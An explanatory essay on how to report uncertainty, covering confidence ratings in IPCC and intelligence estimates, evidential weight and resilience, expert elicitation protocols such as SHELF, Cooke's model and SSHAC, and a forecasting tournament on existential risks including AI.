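Suppose the analysts have a single informant. They would put the chance that Sylvania will invade at 97% if the informant is honest and 10% if not, and they think honesty and dishonesty equally likely. Their probability of an invasion is then 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 10% = 53.5%, a "roughly even chance". If they have already allowed for dishonesty and still get 97%, a low confidence rating adds no information about whether Sylvania will invade. If they have not, the low rating is a sign that 97% is only their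 probability of an invasion if the informant is honest.

Readers may want to lower a probability that is rated "low confidence", as the IPCC experts in the survey by Kause and colleagues seem to have done, but the rating does not indicate by how much.

In standard decision theory, a probability does not need a confidence rating. A person who maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this total is the same whether the probability comes from excellent or ambiguous evidence. Most decision theorists consider it a mistake to prefer betting on known odds, though many people do.

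### Two estimates of 10%

Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and James M. Joyce gave a Bayesian account in which weight shows up as *resilience*, meaning how little a probability moves when more evidence arrives.

For example, two engineers, Ada and Ben, both estimate a 10% chance that a new valve will fail in its first year. Neither knows the true failure rate, so each describes their uncertainty about it with a *Beta distribution*. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, define the distribution, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each valve they observe adds 1 to *a* if it fails within the year, or 1 to *b* if it survives.

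| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
| Chance that the next valve fails | 1/10 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Failure rates that hold the middle 90% of their belief | 0.6–28% | 8.5–11.6% |
| Chance after one further failure | 2/11 = 18.2% | 101/1,001 = 10.1% |
| Chance after one further survival | 1/11 = 9.1% | 100/1,001 = 9.99% |

The difference between them doesn't matter for a single bet made now. A ticket that pays $100 if the next valve fails is worth $10 to both, because its value depends only on the average of the distribution.

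It does matter if they can wait and learn. Suppose their utility has ordered 100 of these valves. A failure costs $100,000, and a guard that prevents it costs $15,000. At 10%, the expected loss per valve is $10,000, so neither engineer would buy guards today. But the utility could test one valve for a year first. If it fails, Ada's expected loss rises to about $18,200 per valve, and each guard would save about $3,200. Ada gives this a 10% chance, so the test is worth about $320 per valve to her, or $32,000 for all 100. The test is worth nothing to Ben because he would skip the guards whatever the result.

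A Bayesian can accept all of this and still see no need for a confidence rating. Ada gives the next valve a 10% chance of failing and, if it fails, gives the one after it an 18.2% chance, so her probability that both fail is about 1.8%. Ben's figures are 10% and 10.1%, so his is about 1.0%. They agree on the probability they published but disagree on many others. Ada could publish those other probabilities instead of a "low confidence" rating, which would summarize them only crudely.

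Resilience also explains why only one of the statements about Sylvania is nonsensical. When people expect to learn something tomorrow, their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they may have tomorrow. If the analysts are at 97%, the chance that new evidence will bring them down to 50% or lower is at most 6%, because a 6% chance of having 50% doubt tomorrow accounts for all of their 3% doubt today. They therefore cannot expect to change their minds when they are almost certain, although they easily could at 60%.

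Small probabilities can change by a large factor. Someone who puts a risk at 1% can, without contradiction, also think there is a one-in-ten chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 10%. Two equal estimates of the risk of a rare disaster can therefore call for very different amounts of further research.

### Events that happen only once

Valves fail often enough for people to learn their failure rate, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to update an estimate afterwards. In *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, a thesis on the IPCC's ratings, Harris raises a related objection to Skyrms and Joyce. In their examples, a person's probability always depends on beliefs about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias. Harris concludes that these examples do not show that weight appears as resilience when there is no such chance to learn about.

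The objection applies to Ada and Ben, but resilience doesn't need a failure rate. Suppose two analysts both give a 60% chance that Sylvania will invade, and both think tomorrow's satellite photograph is equally likely to show fuel trucks at the border or an empty road. The first analyst would move to 90% if it showed trucks and 30% if it showed an empty road, while the second would move only to 62% or 58%. The second estimate is more resilient, even though the invasion is a one-off event. For such events, resilience is always relative to a particular piece of evidence, so authors have to name it.

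Harris is right that an estimate's resilience (how little further study would change it) can differ from its weight (how much evidence is behind it). Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030. Any answer relies heavily on speculation, but further study is unlikely to change it much, so the estimate is resilient but has little weight. Conversely, a doctor who has run a dozen tests may still put a diagnosis at 50% while waiting for a biopsy that will settle it. One confidence rating cannot describe both the evidence an author has and the evidence still to come.

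### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision*, reject the Bayesian's starting point that an author always has a single probability. They use an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, the evidence supports a probability of 50% for heads. If nobody has ever tossed it, they think the evidence supports only a set of probabilities, perhaps every one from 0 to 100%.

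Under one proposal, authors sort the possible probabilities into nested sets. The smallest set contains their best estimates and has the lowest confidence grade. Each larger set includes the smaller ones and gets a higher grade, because the authors are surer that it contains the right probability. Decision-makers use the smallest set that reaches the grade they require, and they require a higher grade when the stakes are higher or when they are more cautious.

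Within that set, they can apply a rule called maximin expected utility. For each action *f*, they calculate the expected utility under every probability *p* in the set *C* and keep the lowest:

V(*f*) = min<sub>*p* ∈ *C*</sub> EU<sub>*p*</sub>(*f*)

They then choose the action for which V is highest. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill also allow less cautious rules, such as using a weighted average of the lowest and highest values.

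The ranges in the table below come from their example about rain tomorrow, but the payoffs are invented. Holding an outdoor event gains 4 units if it stays dry and loses 2 if it rains, and cancelling gives 0.

| Stakes | Chance of rain | Lowest expected value of going ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40–60% | 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 | Go ahead |
| Medium | 30–70% | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 | Cancel |
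| High | 10–90% | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4 | Cancel |

The organiser goes ahead when a unit is $10, as it might be for a picnic, but cancels when a unit is $10,000, as it might be for a concert, even though every gain and loss has grown in proportion. An expected-utility maximiser whose single estimate is 50% would go ahead with both.

The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote on climate policy, gives the orthodox answer: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". On this view, people who lack firm probabilities should estimate them as best they can. A Bayesian would add that caution belongs in the values assigned to outcomes. If losing $20,000 would bankrupt the organiser, that loss is more than a thousand times as bad as losing $20, and expected utility already accounts for this. If the loss would not bankrupt the organiser, cancelling the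 concert gives up $10,000 on average by the organiser's own best estimate.

Attaching numerical weights to the probabilities would not settle the dispute, because averaging them by weight gives a single probability, which the decision-maker would then use as a Bayesian does. IPCC confidence levels do not supply such weights anyway, since they rank findings without indicating how much more confident the authors are in one than in another.

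The proposal is useful regardless of who is right about decisions. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill recommend that authors report the same outcome at more than one confidence level. The IPCC's 2013 report gave less than a 10% chance, with medium confidence, that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 6°C. It could have added, say, that the chance is less than 20% with high confidence. Readers could already work out a looser limit from the report, which rated warming of 1.5–4.5°C "likely" with high confidence. That leaves at most a 34% chance of warming outside that range, including warming above 6°C. Publishing such pairs would give planners some idea of how far off a medium-confidence figure could be, which the 2021 finding on climate sensitivity did not.

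Authors would need a common scale first, because two teams may mean different things by "high confidence". *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a comment on the proposal, casts doubt on whether anyone could build one, because researchers have no principled way to rank probability distributions that are all consistent with the evidence. Most distributions in published climate studies reflect only one line of evidence, so the comment recommends combining them into one instead of ranking them. It also finds a conflict with Keynes's idea of evidential weight. If all the sets of distributions take account of the same evidence, they have the same weight, so weight cannot separate medium from high confidence.

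Helgeson, Bradley and Hill replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025) that this criticism reflects an "overzealous Bayesianism" unsuited to the IPCC. They said they had not committed to any one procedure for producing the sets, and that IPCC authors had used a version of the disputed procedure in the sixth assessment. That use answers the charge that nobody could carry out the procedure, but the ranking problem is harder to answer. An author who writes "at most 20%, with high confidence" should be able to explain why 25% falls outside the set. Without that explanation, an outsider cannot check the limit.

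### What IPCC likelihoods leave out

IPCC authors often leave some of their doubts out of the probability, although the Bayesian objection assumes that authors include them all. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes some IPCC likelihoods as Bayesian probabilities and others as confidence levels from classical statistics, which measure how often a method would capture the true value in the long run. Neither kind includes the chance that the method itself is wrong, unless the authors add it.

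Experts sometimes seem to account for doubts about the evidence in the likelihood itself. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* used three studies to estimate the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, each with a 90% range. It took the smallest range that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely", not "very likely". Since this range is wider than any of the three, the lower likelihood apparently left room for errors that the studies might share. In other findings, such doubts may appear only in the confidence level. A reader who sees "likely, medium confidence" cannot tell whether the experts have already lowered the likelihood.

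Philosophers have tried to find one meaning that fits all the IPCC's uses. Jones, a lead author of three IPCC assessments, took likelihood to describe the world and confidence to describe the authors' knowledge of it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that likelihoods calculated from climate models are objective only in that they are mechanical and do not depend on any one expert's beliefs. In *Confidence* (2018), he treats a likelihood as the range of probabilities that experts accept as reasonable, and confidence as something close to resilience, a judgment of how well that range will hold up against future evidence. He approves of expressing confidence in words because probabilities of probabilities are murky and come with no obvious rules for decisions.

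Harris argues that neither interpretation fits the IPCC's instructions. Authors must assess confidence first and may add a likelihood only if confidence is high enough, but they can't judge how robust a probability is before they have estimated it. They also give confidence levels to findings that have no likelihood, such as the shrinking of Northern Hemisphere snow cover.

Basing confidence on evidence and agreement is also contested. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, finds three conceptual problems in the framework even on a charitable reading, and traces them to untenable assumptions about how to combine evidence. Harris reports that Wüthrich finds it odd that evidence could be robust and agreement low, since scientists presumably base their views on the evidence. Inconsistent results may also be counted twice, because they lower the evidence rating and may then lower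 the agreement rating. Friedman and Zeckhauser defend rating evidence and agreement separately, because climate scientists can run detailed, rigorous simulations and still get different answers from different models. Readers should know about both the rigour and the disagreement.

### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" covers at least three things, each of which matters for different decisions.

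*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which an estimate depends on evidence about the case at hand rather than the analyst's prior beliefs. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure the reactor belonged to a weapons programme but had found no other parts of one. He recalls saying, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush decided not to strike, because the policy required an imminent threat and the low confidence made it hard to justify claiming one. Hayden's statement resembles the "nonsensical" one about Sylvania, but it makes sense if "low confidence" means that the estimate came mainly from background knowledge. A court makes the same distinction when it refuses to convict on a stereotype, however accurate.

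*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far informed people could differ. In the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's team put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistaken Iraq estimate. If both had said only "moderate confidence", this difference in reasoning would have stayed hidden.

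*Responsiveness to new information* is how much analysts expect their estimate to change with further work, given the time and money available. It resembles resilience but depends on what they can find out. Obama waited from autumn 2010 to spring 2011 while officials tried other ways of identifying the compound's occupants. Once they had run out of methods, further delay only gave the occupants more time to leave.

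Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals respond to these differences. In August 2016, 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career officers and officials, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a possible terrorist plot. Each text gave one of two probabilities, 15 points apart, such as 60% or 75% that the hostages were in a building. It also described the evidence as scarce or plentiful, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and their estimate as likely or unlikely to change with more investigation. The researchers varied these four features at random. Participants rated four statements about the decision on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change in their ratings, taken from the supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

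| Change in the text | Support for acting | Willingness to delay | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Plentiful reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

The +0.25, −0.05 and −0.14 are too small to rule out chance. Together, the three kinds of confidence moved support for acting by 0.91 points, slightly more than a 15-point change in probability did. As expected from the valve example, the prospect of learning more had its largest effect on willingness to delay. Disagreement among analysts hardly affected this willingness when they expected further investigation to help (5.3 with significant disagreement, 5.2 with minimal), but raised it from 4.3 to 5.0 when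 they didn't.

The experiment shows that professionals use these descriptions, but it doesn't establish that they should. A Bayesian would call it a mistake to support a raid less because the evidence is thin if the probability is the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against reading the effects as a guide to real decisions, which involve many other pressures.

Their other experiment tested whether people without training can tell the three meanings apart. They recruited 1,000 people online, who each answered 10 of 20 forecasting questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. For each probability, participants rated on five-point scales whether they had reliable information, whether reasonable people could disagree, and whether more study could change their answer. Participants gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the correlations between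 the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

The differences also followed a pattern, so the ratings were not just noise. For the Clinton question, participants said they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but they also saw more room than usual for disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser did not check whether the ratings were right. They could have asked the same people again a month later to see whether the answers rated unlikely to change had changed less.

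### What to write beside the number

A confidence rating makes sense beside a probability if the probability already reflects all the author's doubts about the event and the rating describes only what the estimate is based on and how it might change. Readers should then use the probability without adjusting it for the rating, and use the rating to decide whether to wait, investigate or ask for a second opinion. If the author assumed that a model or an informant was right when estimating the probability, they should label it as conditional and also give the probability that the assumption is true.

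One word cannot carry this information, but a few sentences can. The examples below are for a 60% chance that Sylvania will invade Freedonia.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the number allows for bad sources and methods | "The 60% includes a one-in-four chance that our informant is lying." |
| How much depends on evidence about this case | "Without the informant, Sylvania's past behaviour alone would lead us to say 40%." |
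| What others concluded from the same evidence | "Five analysts read the file and gave between 35% and 80%." |
| What would change the number, and by how much | "Fuel trucks at the border would raise it to 90%, and an empty road would lower it to 30%. We think the two equally likely." |

Directive 203 already calls for analysts to give indicators where appropriate, but not the size or probability of the resulting change in the estimate. Including both lets outsiders check whether the numbers are consistent, even for an event that can happen only once. The two possible results described earlier average (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%, which matches the estimate. If someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and says that two equally likely test results would leave it at 10% or raise it to 30%, the average is 20%, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong. A reader can find this mistake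 before anyone runs the test.

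## Evidence dossiers and recorded reasons in expert elicitation

An author who writes down the reasons for a 60% estimate only after settling on it may no longer remember how they reached it. Organisers of a formal expert elicitation avoid this by compiling the evidence before anyone gives an estimate and taking notes while the experts are still debating.

### SHELF, from dossier to agreed curve

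The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of forms, advice and software for running elicitations. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, guidance for the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, adapts SHELF to estimating survival beyond the end of a trial. For example, a health agency deciding whether to pay for a new cancer drug might need to know how many patients will be alive after ten years, when the trial followed them for only three.

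The organisers first compile an evidence dossier. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* advises them to use bullet points where possible and put the details in appendices. The experts read a draft and point out missing literature, which the organisers add if they consider it relevant. The organisers should also list the suggestions they rejected, because otherwise a reader cannot tell which evidence the experts did not see.

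At the workshop, a facilitator trains the experts in judging probabilities and gives them a practice question. The facilitator then records on a form who attended, their expertise and interests, the evidence, and the exact definition of the quantity they will estimate. The definition needs to be exact because "alive ten years after diagnosis" and "alive ten years after the first dose" would lead to different estimates.

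Next, each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. For ten-year survival, one expert might give a range of 5–50%, a median of 22%, and quartiles of 16% and 30%. This expert considers the true share equally likely to be below 16%, between 16% and 22%, between 22% and 30%, or above 30%.

The facilitator shows the experts everyone's answers and asks them to explain the differences. For example, one expert may expect a drug to stop working after four years, while another has seen similar drugs cure a minority of patients.

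The group then has to agree on a single distribution, which need not match anyone's own view. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) describes how the facilitator gets this distribution by asking what an imaginary *rational impartial observer* would believe after reading the dossier and listening to the discussion. The group might decide that the observer would see a 30% chance that survival is below 16% and a 20% chance that it is above 32%. The facilitator fits a curve to these judgments and tells the experts what else it implies, such as a 5% chance that survival is above 45%, so they can revise it.

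A second SHELF form records the experts' individual figures, the main arguments, the group's probabilities and the final curve. An outsider can see how far apart the experts started and refit the curve. But nobody can recalculate how the individual views led to the group's probabilities, so a reader depends on the notes of the discussion. SHELF's developers write on its website that an untrained facilitator who carefully follows the documents should be able to run a competent elicitation. The forms make it hard to skip a stage, but a facilitator can still fill them with vague notes.

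### Combining answers with a formula

Gosling (2018) describes SHELF as behavioural aggregation, in which a group shares information and reaches a consensus through discussion. A forceful speaker may influence that consensus too much. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss the question without negotiating a consensus. They first study the question and privately give an estimate with reasons. They then see one another's answers, usually under code names, and discuss them. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

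For an uncertain quantity, each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate, and a probability that the range contains the truth. Experts choose different probabilities, so the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 10, with a range of 4–20 and 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance to each end by 80/60:

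10 − 6 × 80/60 = 2, and 10 + 10 × 80/60 ≈ 23.3

This assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence, which is crude, but an outsider can repeat the calculation and the averaging.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. The experiment tested the protocol as a whole, so it cannot show how much the background information contributed.

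Roger Cooke's *classical model* adds test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them. The *statistical accuracy* score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck:

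score = P(χ²<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2*N* Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* ln(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*))

*N* is the number of questions, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of true answers in each interval, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the expected share, and χ²<sub>3</sub> is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the four intervals, the score is 1. If they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times, the expert's 90% ranges have missed eight answers instead of the expected two, and the score is about 0.006. With ten questions and the same proportions, the score would be about 0.10, so a short test often cannot distinguish overconfidence from bad luck.

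The organisers give each expert one score for statistical accuracy and another that rewards narrow ranges. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and may give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Anyone who has the answers can recalculate the weights.

Many experts do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that 227 of 320 experts in 33 studies had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), they weighted experts by their scores on some of the test questions and tried the weights on the rest. The weighted combinations beat simple averages in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by accuracy multiplied by informativeness.

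When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights, the weighted combinations had only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of simple averages, but were about twice as informative. Weighting therefore produced much narrower ranges but made calibration somewhat worse. The test questions may also be a poor guide to how well experts can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, since the questions have to be about something else.

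### Separate reports for separate readers

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers SHELF, Cooke's model and the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds without having to meet. The guidance sets out separate documents for different readers. Those who will use the numbers get a short report on the results. Most people will read only this report, as with the IPCC's summaries. Reviewers get a technical report on how the organisers chose the experts, asked the questions and combined the answers. Each expert gets a record of their own input and can correct it if the organisers misunderstood.

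### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In 1989 two research groups published estimates of how often earthquake shaking of a given strength would occur at nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute covered most of the same ones. Livermore questioned its experts individually. The institute grouped its earthquake-source experts into teams, and its own analysts weighted the models of how the ground would shake.

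Their mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, although their medians were much closer. One expert's extreme estimate can cause such a gap. Suppose five experts estimate that dangerous shaking will occur 1, 1, 2, 2 and 94 times in 100,000 years. The median is 2 but the mean is 20, and without the fifth expert the mean would be 1.5.

Because the disagreement mattered for policy and later comparisons never fully explained it, the NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), its seven members concluded that such differences came mainly from procedure, not geology. In some earlier studies, no single person or team was responsible for the combined result. Experts had too little time to challenge one another in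 person, and some never saw what their own inputs implied about the hazard. Organisers had also handled experts with outlying views awkwardly or not at all.

The committee's main remedy was to have experts first evaluate the competing models for themselves and then estimate the range of views in the whole informed technical community, with a weight for each view. In one of the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but they gave very similar weights to the full set.

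This resembles SHELF's impartial observer but has the advantage of referring to a real community, so a critic can name a seismologist whose model the team overlooked. With SHELF, nobody can show that the imaginary observer would have thought differently.

Budnitz and colleagues also separated three roles that earlier studies had often mixed up. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, a *resource expert* explains a data set without taking sides, and an *evaluator* weighs all the models. One person can switch between roles but has to make the switch clear.

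### Study levels and peer review

The committee defined four levels of study. The team sizes below come from the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

| Level | How the evaluators learn what others think | Who builds the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They review the literature | A team of about two |
| 2 | They also contact outside experts individually | A small team |
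| 3 | They also question outside experts at workshops | A team of five or more for each main part of the model |
| 4 | They attend similar workshops | For each part, 5–10 experts or 4–6 small teams, whose separate models a facilitator combines |

At Level 2, the team must write up its conversations with outside experts and get the experts' written agreement that the record is accurate. Level 3 is much more expensive, but it became the norm for US nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and all of them now rely on a Level 3 study.

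A Level 3 study team builds a shared database as it works, instead of starting with a finished dossier. At the first workshop, it identifies the most important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents of competing models defend them. At the third, peer reviewers question the team about its preliminary model. The database includes a bibliography, which later shows what literature the evaluators knew about. They don't have to use every published model, but must explain in writing why they left any out. They may not give a tiny weight to a model they consider indefensible just to look inclusive.

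The team arranges the surviving models as weighted branches of a *logic tree*. Suppose model A has a weight of 0.6 and gives dangerous shaking a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, while model B has a weight of 0.4 and gives 4 in 10,000. The weighted mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 in 10,000. If a critic persuades the team to halve model B's weight, raising model A's to 0.8, the mean drops to 1.6 in 10,000. The NRC wants enough detail for an external reviewer to reproduce the whole analysis. The reviewer cannot derive the 0.6 weight by calculation, but can dispute the team's reasons for choosing it.

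At least two peer reviewers follow a SSHAC project from the planning stage, because a reviewer who arrives at the end may find an omission that forces the team to start almost from scratch. They check whether the team considered all the relevant data and models and justified its choices in the report, rather than deciding whether they agree with the model. At the end, they state their conclusions in a letter. The team needs their endorsement, unlike an IPCC team, which publishes after answering its reviewers' comments. The regulator can still reject an endorsed study.

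The endorsement matters because, as the 2018 guidelines acknowledge, no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range of defensible views. The guidelines therefore rely on good procedure, whereas Cooke's method scores the experts. If most seismologists shared a mistaken belief, a team could follow every rule and still reproduce it.

The guidelines also advise teams not to document their preliminary models in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into a text become reluctant to change it.

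### What an outsider can see and repeat

| Protocol | Who assembles the evidence | Are reasons tied to named experts? | Can an outsider repeat the calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | The organisers, with additions from the experts | The form names the participants, but organisers can use letters for individual answers | The curve fitting, but not the group's agreement |
| IDEA | The organisers, with additions from the experts | Usually to code names | Yes, with the second-round answers |
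| Cooke's model | The organisers; experts may also use their own sources | Usually to codes in the published report | Yes, with the answers to all the questions |
| EFSA's guidance | The organisers | Usually not in the published reports | Depends on the method |
| SSHAC | The evaluators and a database manager, with help from outside experts | To a named team, or at Level 4 to each expert | Yes, but not the choice of weights |

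Protocols with the simplest formulas are the easiest to repeat, but a reader who can reproduce an average may still not know why one expert said 5% and another 40%. Budnitz and colleagues liked the transparency of mathematical methods but thought they were too limited to include everything that matters, so their own process combines a formula with extensive argument.

Code names make it safer for experts to give honest estimates. An engineer who works for a power company, for example, may privately think the earthquake risk is higher than the company has stated, but might lower the estimate if it appeared beside their real name. However, when experts use code names, readers cannot tell whether the lowest estimate came from someone with a financial interest in it, or check whether the same person gave a different figure elsewhere.

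Cooke's usual compromise is to publish the experts' names and their answers but not who gave which answer. The organisers keep a record of who gave each answer and can show it to qualified reviewers. On a small panel, the recorded reasons may still identify an expert, for instance if only one member has worked on the fault in question.

The SSHAC process leans towards accountability. The evaluators take joint responsibility for their model, and at Level 4 each expert documents and answers for their own interpretation. To limit the pressure on participants, the NRC wants them to speak for themselves and not for their employers, and recommends recording possible conflicts of interest. This accountability suits a field whose experts already argue under their own names in journals, but it would be harder on employees who risk their jobs by contradicting their company.

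### When everyone reads the same dossier

The usual argument for a dossier is that people rely too much on evidence they happen to know or remember. Giving every expert the same evidence should reduce this bias and make any remaining disagreement more likely to be about how to weigh that evidence.

Researchers have much less evidence that dossiers improve calibration than they have about test questions, because most studies evaluate a whole protocol rather than the dossier alone. Researchers could test dossiers directly by giving one to a random half of a panel and asking everyone questions with known answers.

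A dossier can also lead all the experts to make the same error. In the earlier pump example, one logged failure was really a power cut. Ten engineers who read those logs may all start from 10% instead of 7.5%, and averaging their answers will not remove the mistake.

How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the experts' errors. If each of *n* experts has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

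σ √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

Suppose ten experts are each typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 3.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.4 points, and expanding the panel to 100 experts only reduces this to 7.1. Experts with correlated errors may also agree more closely, which a reader could mistake for stronger evidence.

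Inviting experts to add missing studies reduces this risk, as does hearing from proponents of rival models. Organisers could also ask experts for a rough estimate before handing out the dossier and publish it next to the later one. If ten engineers' estimates ranged from 2% to 30% before they read the logs and from 9% to 11% afterwards, readers would know that the agreement came from the logs.

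## Written rationales in forecasting tournaments on existential risk

Organisers of expert elicitations collect reasons mainly so that reviewers can check the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants could also earn money by writing persuasive reasons. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes, and of many smaller, nearer-term events.

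Some participants were *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the following two years. The others were experts, whom the institute found through organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories. Summaries that Hadshar and Williams each wrote with the institute disagree about the size of each group. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

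### The forecasts and the team rationales

In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. Participants later joined teams, where they discussed one another's forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The organisers asked each team to combine its members' rationales on a shared page, with the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, arguments for higher and lower forecasts that the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. IPCC authors, by contrast, publish only their joint view. For security reasons, the organisers made one exception and asked about catastrophic pathogens only in surveys without written reasons.

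In the two main AI questions, catastrophe meant AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI reducing the human population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
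| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median estimate is almost six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Both groups answered the same questions about the same dates, which makes their figures easier to compare than most. But the organisers asked for all-things-considered estimates, so each forecaster had to guess which policies governments would adopt, a limitation that Williams acknowledges.

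### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but no one can check the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 for decades. For its longer-range questions, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all of them are lazy, they can win by answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too, because no other answer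 can win.

The tournament used a softer version of reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Suppose a participant gives AI extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, and predicts medians of 1% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the predictions are off by 0.62 and 2 percentage points. The score depends on these two errors and not on the participant's own 10%. People with unusual views can therefore state them without losing points, but the score doesn't directly reward them for getting their own forecast right.

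Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. Friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance. Forecasters might also ignore evidence they think nobody else has seen, such as an article in a rarely read language. As a remedy, they propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Written rationales also help, because a forecaster who describes the article to others no longer has to ignore it.

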